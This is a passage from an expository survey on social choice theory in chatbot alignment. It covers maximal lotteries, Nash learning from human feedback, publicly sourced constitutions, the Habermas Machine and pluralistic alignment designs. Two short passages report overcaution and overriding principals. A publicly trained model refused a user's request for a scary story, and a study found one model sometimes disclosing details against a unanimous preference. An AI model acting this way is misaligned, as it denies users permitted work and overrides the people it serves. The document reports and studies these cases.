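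The rule therefore always gives an answer, if we accept a lottery as one. With an odd number of people and no ties in their rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that profiles with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare, and that linear programming can find a maximal lottery efficiently.

The rule also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option. Any lottery that might select y would therefore lose to the same lottery with y's probability moved to x, so a maximal lottery never selects y. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. The size of each majority affects the probabilities when there is a cycle, but how strongly people hold their preferences never affects them.

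### What happens to Arrow's conditions

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about rules that rank lotteries instead of options. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one such rule treats everyone alike, respects unanimity and satisfies a version of independence. It ranks lotteries by their average margins, with the maximal lottery at the top.

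This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the rule gives up transitivity. In the example, a for certain beats b for certain, which beats c for certain, which beats a for certain. The rule works despite this cycle because at least one lottery is unbeaten.

Independence also has a narrower meaning here than one might expect. The comparison between two lotteries over a and b doesn't depend on c, but the lottery the group chooses can depend on whether c is available. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer a to b. With only those two options, b is never chosen. Adding an option c that completes a cycle of two-to-one majorities raises b's probability to one third.

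If two groups have the same maximal lottery, it is also maximal for the combined group, because the combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. Most voting rules lack this property. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), no other method both has it and satisfies a strong condition on how to treat groups of similar options.

### From options to whole chatbots

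Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which applies the same idea to training. Developers fit a *preference model*, which takes a question and two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for the chatbot whose answers do best against its toughest rival. By the minimax argument, people prefer its answers to any rival's at least half the time.

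*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is the maximal lottery over possible answers. The result holds even when people are indifferent between two answers, as long as they pick one at random. It assumes that training can produce any distribution of answers, with no penalty for differing from the original model.

A chatbot has far too many possible answers for linear programming, so developers approximate the solution through *self-play*, in which the chatbot competes against itself. In the version that *Jackpot!* uses, each round works as follows:

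1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question.
2. Each answer's score is the average share of people who would prefer it to the others.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores are average win rates, as in Borda's method, but the rival answers change as the chatbot changes. If the chatbot mostly gives a, then c scores highest and training shifts the chatbot towards c. Then b scores highest, and once training has shifted the chatbot towards b, a scores highest again. The chatbot can keep cycling like this from round to round, so the method's final output is an equal mixture of the models from all rounds, which can settle close to the maximal lottery.

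### Three tests with colours

The researchers behind *Jackpot!* compared self-play with RLHF by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons for each population:

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
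| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green every time | About a third each |

In the first population, RLHF follows Borda's method and picks red, although three of the five people rank blue first. If green, which nobody ranks first, is removed, RLHF picks blue instead. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so RLHF picked green by chance in that training run.

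These results confirm the theory in a very easy case, showing that self-play can find the lottery when there are three one-word answers and the majorities are known. Self-play used the shares of votes in the data directly, while RLHF had to learn a reward model from the same data. The researchers also filled a tenth of each self-play batch with evenly drawn colour names, which helped keep all three colours in use. For real text, *Jackpot!* cites two earlier studies in which methods of this kind wrote better summaries than RLHF, as judged by a language model. Those studies support the method's general quality but don't test how it handles disagreement.

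### When no score can match the majorities

One argument for NLHF is that a reward model cannot represent a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a reward model *captures* the majority's preferences if it scores x above y whenever most people prefer x to y. The paper shows that, assuming no ties, such a reward model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, since any set of scores puts the answers in a transitive order.

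With three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six strict rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain under the paper's assumptions, and a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers when there are three raters, and the rate approaches one over the number of answers when there are many.

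These results hold even if some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits, but they apply to a fixed number of raters judging more and more answers. In the paper's model of popularity, the chance that a person ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights all differ and the population is large enough, the more popular answer wins every contest and there is no cycle. The cycles in these results therefore come from the small panel of raters. Real groups choosing among a few options may also have winners, as they did on all thirteen issues in the deliberative polls.

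A majority cycle is a problem for reward models if the aim is to follow majorities, but it does not show that they are the wrong tool. When the aim is to maximise average utility instead, the ideal ranking is always transitive, so a single score for each answer can represent it.

The same paper shows when NLHF gives more than one answer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the chatbot always gives it, even when the other answers form a cycle. In one example, the chatbot always gives an answer that beats its three rivals with only 53%, 52% and 51% support. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the chatbot chooses at random among at least three answers.

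All of these come from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. But the chatbot may never choose some answers in this set. In an example with four answers in a cycle, three each have a probability of one third and the fourth has a probability of zero, although two-thirds of people prefer it to one of the other three.

### How accurate the preference model must be

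Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is a function Ψ of the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Ψ can represent a deliberate choice by the developers or an error in the preference model. They prove that training finds the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for shares above one half and less than Ψ(½) for shares below it. Training can therefore find the Condorcet winner even if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as the model correctly identifies which answer each majority prefers.

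Staying inside the Smith set when there is no Condorcet winner is harder. If Ψ has no jump at one half, it must also satisfy

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

For a preference model, this means the predicted shares for x over y and for y over x must add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee this. Developers could enforce it by running the model on both orders of the pair and averaging the first prediction with 100% minus the second.

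A more ambitious goal is *preference matching*. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this means giving each answer with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, the chatbot gives that answer 51% of the time, whereas a chatbot trained with NLHF gives it every time.

Shi and colleagues prove that no game of a practical kind can achieve preference matching in general, meaning that no such game has the target as its only solution for every possible target. In these games, the payoff between two different answers is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, the payoff between identical answers is a constant, and neither the function nor the constant depends on how many answers are possible. Payoffs that depend on the number of answers do work, but for a chatbot that number is enormous and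 unknown. A modified form of RLHF can match preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the obstacle is specific to games.

Matching makes sense when users ask for an opinion or a story, but it can be dangerous when they ask for medical advice. Suppose the only two replies about the antidepressant are "Call your doctor first" and "Yes, you can stop today", and 2% of people prefer the second. A chatbot that matched preferences would tell one user in fifty that they can stop today.

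### The guarantee on average utility

The lottery method mentioned in the last section is the maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues explain. It keeps distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility, to the unavoidable minimum, even though it ignores how strongly people feel.

A short calculation shows where the guarantee comes from. Let η, the reliability of people's choices, be 4.6. Let u be a person's utility for an answer drawn from the lottery and v their utility for the answer with the highest average. The shape of the curve σ ensures that

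σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ 1.15u − 0.49v.

The left side is the chance that the person chooses the lottery's answer, minus one half. Averaged over everyone and over all draws, this difference is at least zero, because no answer beats a maximal lottery. So 1.15 times the lottery's average utility must be at least 0.49 times the best possible average, and the distortion is at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.3. The same calculation for other values of η gives a bound equal to the distortion that no method can avoid.

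The calculation uses only the win rate for each pair, so how often each answer appears in the comparisons doesn't affect the result. When training penalises drift from the original model, the guarantee covers only comparisons with other chatbots that drift no further.

### Losing probability by gaining support

For lotteries, the natural version of vote-monotonicity is that raising an option in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. Maximal lotteries fail this test. In the example with ten people, suppose the one person whose ranking is bac moves a to the top, changing their ranking to abc. Now 70% prefer a to b, and the other majorities stay the same.

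| Ranking of the tenth person | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| bac | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| abc | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Option a has lost a fifth of its probability even though it gained a supporter. It now beats b by a larger margin, so always choosing a is a stronger rival to the lottery. To tie with that rival, the lottery must choose c more often, because c beats a. The person who moved a up has made c, their last choice, much more likely.

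The same numbers show that a person can benefit from lying. If the tenth person's true ranking is abc, reporting bac raises the probability of both their first and second choices. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that maximal lotteries avoid some of the manipulation that affects rules that don't use chance, but they don't avoid all of it.

### Close votes and near-copies

Under the maximal lottery, a 51% majority gets its way every time, as in an ordinary vote. When a group is split almost evenly between two opposite rankings, one member changing sides can switch the result from one extreme to the other. The result moves in the same direction as that member, but monotonicity along the scale, as Curello and Sinander define it, ignores how many people hold each ranking. The same two rankings are present before and after the switch, so their condition requires the same result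 both times. The maximal lottery therefore fails it, as the median rule does.

Close votes can also make the lottery sensitive to near-copies. The clumsy copy of b that skewed the reward model doesn't change the lottery's result, because a still beats both versions and keeps all the probability. Exact copies are harmless too. But Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. For example, suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so the chatbot always gives a. If we add a slightly better version of b that 50.1% prefer to a, and that also beats the original b, the chatbot will always give the new version.

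A *random dictatorship* avoids these sudden switches by picking a member at random and using their favourite. A group split 51 to 49 gets the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ranking matters only if they are picked. *Jackpot!* compares a language model before fine-tuning to a random dictatorship in which each person's chance of being picked is proportional to how much text they have written.

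However, a random dictatorship never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite, and it gives some probability to answers that almost everyone rejects. If three of five people rank answer *a* first, it still picks another answer 40% of the time. Those three would rather have *a* every time, and the maximal lottery always picks it.

### Different answers to the same question

When there is no Condorcet winner, two people who ask the same question can get different answers by chance. Halpern and colleagues describe variety as an advantage in creative work, where aligned models tend to recycle a few high-scoring answers. Variety is harder to defend in medical advice. In the example with ten people, half the users who ask about stopping an antidepressant get a full answer and a quarter get a refusal. Each user had the same chances beforehand, the kind of fairness Diamond's coin toss provides,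 but that may not console someone who needed the information and didn't get it.

Users can also ask again. Someone who wants the full answer has a 50% chance of getting it on the first try and an 87.5% chance of getting it at least once in three tries. If the group included refusal in the lottery because some members think the full answer is dangerous, asking repeatedly largely defeats that purpose.

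A company could instead hold the lottery once for each question and give every user the resulting answer. This would treat users alike and stop them from asking again to get a different answer, but the group's disagreement would no longer show in the answers. The company would also have to decide when two differently worded questions count as the same, or a user could get a new draw by rephrasing.

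## Principles and statements drawn from public input

A lottery gives each side of a disagreement a chance of getting its way. Another approach is to look for a statement that most people can accept before a company trains or releases a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked the public how their models should behave, and Google DeepMind has built a system that writes statements of a group's common ground. Each project needed a rule for turning many opinions into one text, and that rule determined how it handled disagreements.

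### A constitution from a public vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to suggest principles for a language model. These would serve as the written rules for constitutional AI, in which a model rather than a person judges answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process that produced the public's list.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They started from 21 statements by the researchers, submitted 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes.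 The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive suggestions, which left 275 statements.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how similarly they had voted. One group had nearly twice as many members as the other. A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Three invented statements show how the rule works:

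| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | No |
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | No |

The last statement has more support overall than the first, but it fails because all the opposition comes from one group. A statement cannot reach the cut-off if more than 28% of either group do not agree with it, even if everyone in the other group does. For the smaller group, 28% is only about a tenth of all participants.

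*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. Principles needed much more than a majority to be included, but the criticism is fair in one respect, since people who voted against a principle would still get a chatbot trained on it.

The rule gives the top score to any statement that everyone supports. It ignores how strongly people feel. It also violates independence, because whether a statement is included depends on votes on other statements, which determine the groups and compete for only 95 places on the list of ideas. An extra "agree" raises a statement's score if the groups stay the same, but it could also move people from one group to the other, so the rule may not be vote-monotone.

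### What the cut-off left out

Most statements caused little disagreement. By Huang and colleagues' measure of polarisation, the typical statement divided people about as much as a seven-to-one vote. The statements that failed because the groups did not agree on them included two opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' starting list, which deliberately included controversial statements.

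The final constitution has 75 principles. One favours the answer that most respects human autonomy, and another the answer that most encourages the common good. Participants therefore endorsed both values without deciding which matters more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

How the model resolves a conflict depends on its training. The model compares a pair of answers under one principle at a time, and the reward model combines the results. The principles therefore act as voters, and the outcome follows Borda's method under the ideal conditions described earlier. A theme covered by several principles gets several votes. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements for this reason, whereas Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

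For the question about stopping an antidepressant, the public constitution favours both the most helpful answer and the least harmful one, and these may differ in how cautious they are. Anthropic's own constitution has a principle against offering medical advice. The researchers' starting list had a similar statement, against acting as if giving official medical or legal advice, but the public constitution contains nothing like it. Participants also gave little support to the statement "AI should not give advice". Filtering for agreement thus produced a list with less specific guidance on this question than the one the company wrote.

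### How the trained model differed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The gap was relatively large for disability, which the public constitution specifically mentions.

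On a test of how closely a model's answers match Americans' political opinions, the public model scored 2 to 3 points lower for every group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. A model can therefore follow principles that people agree on while matching their opinions less closely.

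General principles can also have effects that voters don't foresee. One principle favours the "least scary" answer, and when a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused. Someone who agrees that chatbots shouldn't be frightening may still want a frightening story when they ask for one. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work show participants examples of the model's behaviour before the vote, which might have exposed the problem here. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this was still an open question for constitutional AI in general.

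### Checking OpenAI's rules against public rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose these prompts because the best answer was a matter of opinion. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

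On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training included human preference data, which may have made the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

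OpenAI used two methods, one automated and one manual, to turn these disagreements into proposals. In the first, a model suggested new wording for the Model Spec and kept the suggestions that brought the resulting rankings closer to the participants' own. This resembles Kemeny's rule, which also minimises disagreement, but it allows only rankings that some wording of the Model Spec could produce. In the second, a researcher read people's rankings and reasons and drafted changes.

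OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, so the existing text stayed in force unless the company agreed to change it. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI says its reviewers weighed risks that don't show up in single answers, such as mass manipulation. Participants judged one answer at a time, so this is a good reason not to follow a survey automatically. But the same discretion would let the company turn down any proposal it disliked.

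OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It also focused on preferences that most of them shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

### A dataset that keeps the disagreements

OpenAI researchers took up those disagreements in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the same study had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full version of the dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that conflict. The core version keeps only the criteria with the highest average ratings that are compatible with one another, up to four per prompt.

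One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or discuss the effects on women. The core version calls for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but leaves out religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

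The full version also yields a score for any answer. Each criterion that the answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. How highly people rate a criterion therefore counts for much more than how many people rate it. If sixteen people give a criterion an average of 5, it adds 5 × 2 = 10 points. If one person writes a new criterion and rates it 10, it also adds 10 points, because nobody else had the chance to rate it. If a company trained its models on this score, participants would have a reason to write their own criteria and give them the highest rating.

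To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The scores were a weak guide to what any one person wanted. When two answers had different scores, a person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also built a collective order by averaging each answer's position in people's rankings, which is Borda's method. The scores predicted this order fairly well, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

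The full and core versions predicted the collective order equally well, so dropping the conflicting criteria had almost no effect on predictive accuracy. However, this measure is based on the average and can hardly detect the loss of minority views.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* helps a small group agree on a statement about a political or social question. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure:

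1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the *Schulze method*, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

The system repeats this to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. They then criticise it in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote.

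The Schulze method compares chains of majority victories and measures each chain's strength by the winning vote count in its narrowest victory. In the earlier example with 23 voters, a beats b by 12 votes to 11, b beats c by 13 to 10, and c beats a by 15 to 8. The chain from b through c to a has a strength of 13, while the direct link from a to b has a strength of 12, so b ranks above a. The direct link from b to c also has a strength of 13, while the chain from c through a to b has a strength of 12, so b ranks above c as well and wins.

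This rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it is vote-monotone. It is also independent of clones, which matters here because a language model's drafts may be nearly identical. Like Borda's method, it violates Arrow's independence condition and does not account for how strongly members feel.

### How much agreement it produced

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator. The mediators were participants who received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Independent judges rated its statements as clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The experiment did not test the system against professional mediators.

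Members also said where they stood on each question before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the shares of a group on each side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. In the main experiments, this gap grew by about 8 points on average. In one of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

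Agreement did not change when people only read one another's opinions. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, agreement seemed to rise about as much as it did with the machine, so the increase may come from mediation rather than from AI.

Members' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but writing criticisms gave the minority more influence over the text of the statements. The minority made up 29% of a typical divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

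Even so, about three-fifths of the groups in that experiment were still divided at the end. In a separate online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on a decision. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it fairly reports a disagreement. A group discussing the antidepressant question might unanimously accept "The chatbot should help people make safe and informed decisions about their medication". That statement is compatible with all five levels of caution, so the company would still have to choose among them.

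### Who takes part and who decides

None of these groups represents the people who use chatbots around the world. Anthropic's participants were all American, Google DeepMind's all lived in the UK, and OpenAI's had to read English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger dataset from Meta, with 15,000 participants from five countries. The dataset records people's preferences about chatbot answers, so a developer who uses it still has to decide how to combine them.

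Even the sample in Anthropic's project was small for the way the researchers used it. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement got about 140 votes, only about 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance could easily shift a score by 0.05. The median score was 0.70 and the cut-off was 0.723, so for many statements the outcome may have depended on who happened to see them.

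*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model. This is clearest at OpenAI, where internal reviewers made the final decision. Participants in Anthropic's project had more direct influence on the text, but they did not choose the grouping method, the cut-off or the wording of the final principles. Each of these choices could change the result as much as a change in votes.

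### Whether deliberation escapes Arrow's theorem

Supporters of deliberation often contrast it with voting, because discussion can change what people want instead of just counting it. If everyone ends up with the same ranking, any rule that respects unanimity works. Majority voting works if their rankings are at least single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. The deliberative polls discussed earlier moved groups only part of the way towards this.

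Discussion can also produce new options. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings form a cycle over answering in full (a), giving general information (b) and declining (c). Suppose that while discussing it they think of a fourth option (d), a full answer that begins with the dangers of stopping suddenly and puts the user in touch with a pharmacist. Ana and Chloe rank d first, and Ben ranks it just below b. All three prefer d to a and c, and two of the three prefer it to b, so the group now has a Condorcet winner.

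This solves the problem for these three people, but it doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that must work for every profile. Discussion changes the profile to which a rule is applied, and in a different group, d could just become another option in the cycle. The Habermas Machine still applies a voting rule each time it chooses a statement. Its drafting model also has considerable influence, because the group can only choose among the statements that model writes.

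Anthropic's project avoided the theorem differently, by not producing the complete ranking that Arrow's conditions require. The public constitution takes no position on matters where the two opinion groups disagreed. A legislature can leave such matters undecided, but a chatbot asked about one of them has to respond somehow, and people also disagree about whether it should refuse.

### Debates between AI agents

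*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studies deliberation between two language-model agents rather than people. The agents divide scarce hospital resources, such as intensive-care beds and nursing hours, among eight patients. One agent follows an ethical theory, for example the Rawlsian view that the worst-off patient should do as well as possible. The other has either no ethical guidance or instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as age and race. They exchange proposals and objections over three rounds. Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

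They conclude that debate can lead to a joint allocation that meets standards of fairness neither agent would have reached alone. But each agent submits its own allocation at the end of the debate, and the main results score the two separately. When the Rawlsian agent debated the discriminating one, its final allocation met 59% of the worst-off patient's needs at least in part, compared with 6% for the other agent's allocation. The Rawlsian agent had reached 67% against the opponent without ethical guidance, so debating a biased opponent seems to have made its proposal less fair.

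Chaki and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to converge to Arrow's theorem, and say that debate "navigates rather than resolves" the theorem's constraint. But the theorem does not prevent two agents from agreeing, and a simpler explanation is that the researchers gave them conflicting instructions. Arrow's theorem becomes relevant when the hospital needs a general rule for combining the agents' rankings of possible allocations into one. Always following the Rawlsian agent would be a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, though few people would object when the other agent is instructed to discriminate. The choice is harder when both agents follow respectable ethical theories, and they may still propose different allocations of the same beds after three rounds of debate.

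## Several answers or several models in place of one

When a group remains divided after deliberation, a company can stop looking for one answer that suits everybody and instead have its chatbot lay out several views, adapt to each user, or give different answers in proportion to the support for each. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues for such designs on the grounds that no single way of answering can satisfy groups whose moral views conflict.

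### Groups with no acceptable answer in common

Habib and colleagues describe a chatbot by its *policy*, which gives each possible answer to a question a probability. Every group sorts the answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A policy is universally aligned if every answer it might give is acceptable to every group. The argument has three assumptions:

1. Each group has a consistent view, so it reaches a definite verdict on every answer.
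2. On at least one question, one group accepts an answer that another rejects.
3. Every answer the policy might give is acceptable to at least one group. Habib and colleagues intend this to exclude chatbots that avoid trouble by refusing to answer.

They conclude that no single policy can be aligned with all groups, but the second assumption is too weak to support this. Suppose patients accept levels of caution 1 to 3 and doctors accept levels 3 to 5. The two groups disagree about level 1, but a chatbot that always uses level 3 satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if, on some question, no answer is acceptable to every group, as when patients accept only levels 1 and 2 and doctors accept only levels 4 and 5. Choosing the answer by lottery doesn't help in that case, because every possible answer is unacceptable to at least one group.

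If we treat a group's acceptable answers as tied for first place in its ranking, the corrected theorem becomes the claim that no rule can pick from an empty consensus set. This is hard to dispute and requires neither Arrow's independence condition nor the private rights in Mishra's argument. But the theorem doesn't show how often the consensus set is empty. Ordinary RLHF data can't show this either, because someone who picks the better of two answers may find both acceptable or neither. Habib and colleagues therefore recommend asking people which answers they approve of and which they would veto.

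Habib and colleagues' second result is that an aggregate can be misaligned with every group. Suppose each group accepts only its own favourite answer, and the chatbot picks among these favourites with equal probability. Every group then faces some chance of an answer it rejects. They say that maximising total welfare leads to this equal lottery, and cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But each answer satisfies exactly one group, so every lottery over the favourites produces the same total. This includes always giving one group's favourite, which is fully aligned with that group. The equal lottery follows only if the rule must also treat the groups alike.

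A third result allows for degrees of approval. Suppose each of N groups rates its own favourite answer 1 and every other answer ε. The equal lottery then gives each group an average rating of ε + (1 − ε)/N. If ε is 0.2 and every group needs an average of at least 0.5, the lottery satisfies two groups, which get 0.6 each, but not three, which get about 0.47 each. An answer that every group rated 0.6 would satisfy any number of groups, but the assumed ratings rule out such a compromise.

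### Three designs

The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues proposed three ways to preserve disagreement. *Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. The table applies all three to the question about stopping an antidepressant:

| Design | What the user gets | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that sets out the main reasonable views | Does it cover the views people hold? |
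| Steerable | A reply at the level of caution the user has selected | Does it follow that choice faithfully? |
| Distributional | One level, drawn in proportion to its support | Do the frequencies match the population's? |

The designs differ in how they account for the number of people who hold a view. An Overton reply depends only on which views people hold, so a view held by one person in a hundred can get as much space as the view of the other ninety-nine. A distributional model would give the rarer view 1% of the time. Once a user has chosen a perspective, a steerable model answers from it regardless of how many people share it.

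*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on these designs and related topics, published up to October 2026. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism means little until it specifies whose views count. Only 29 of the works named both a design and a human population to compare the model with. Some of these tested several combinations, for a total of 38:

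| Design | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The choice of population matters because a model can match a population while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example from the survey, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. If a model reverses the two figures, it still correctly predicts that half of the population prefers A.

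### Presenting the range of views

Reinforcement learning can train a model to cover more views in one reply. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), the model lists several perspectives on a situation and then summarises them. A second model matches each perspective with at most one entry on a reference list. The reward is higher when the reply covers more of the list, with a smaller bonus when its perspectives differ. Without that bonus, replies kept getting longer during training, because the model could easily raise its coverage score by repeating itself.

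Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 situations, using another model to estimate how strongly each reply implied the reference views. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 47 out of 100. When told to present several perspectives, the untrained version scored 27 and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39. On a separate benchmark of opinion questions unlike those in training, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.44 to 0.43.

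A language model generated the reference views, and people only reviewed them afterwards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups. They also used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. This may teach a model to present five views even when people agree. A user who asks about suddenly stopping an antidepressant needs to know that it can be dangerous, and presenting that warning as one of five perspectives would obscure it.

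An Overton reply doesn't satisfy everybody either. Ana wants the chatbot to explain the risks in full, and Chloe would rather it declined. If the reply includes both Ana's explanation and the case for declining, Ana gets her way, because the reply describes Chloe's view without acting on it.

### Following a chosen perspective

A steerable model could give Ana and Chloe different answers. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that do this for individuals by treating each person's reward as a mixture of shared components. A few comparisons can then be enough to estimate someone's mixture. Steering by group is riskier. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to a demographic label with a stereotype, and that a large change in its answers doesn't show that the new answers match what members of the group think.

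Faithful steering also requires that a model's decisions don't depend on how someone words the request. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three dilemmas. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the circumstances suggest it should act at once. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, and also varied the stakes.

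With the stakes fixed, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points on at least one dilemma. Raising the stakes had a more orderly effect, since most models' choices either shifted steadily in one direction or stayed the same.

Libert and colleagues also removed the conflict from each dilemma by adding facts that made everyone prefer the same option and explicitly permitting the model to choose it. In a dilemma about disclosing a company's data policy, GPT-5.4 then always chose that option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only a little over 70% of the time, and sometimes still chose to disclose details despite the added facts that the documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. A model that overrides a unanimous preference may also override a user's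 chosen perspective, but the study did not test steering directly and used only three dilemmas.

### Matching a population

Developers can build a distributional model by training directly on survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with a small Llama model and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Jo measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the public's answers, giving more weight to errors between options further apart on the scale. Training reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of the training data. Changing only how random the model's answers were, by the same amount for every question, reduced the gap to 0.17.

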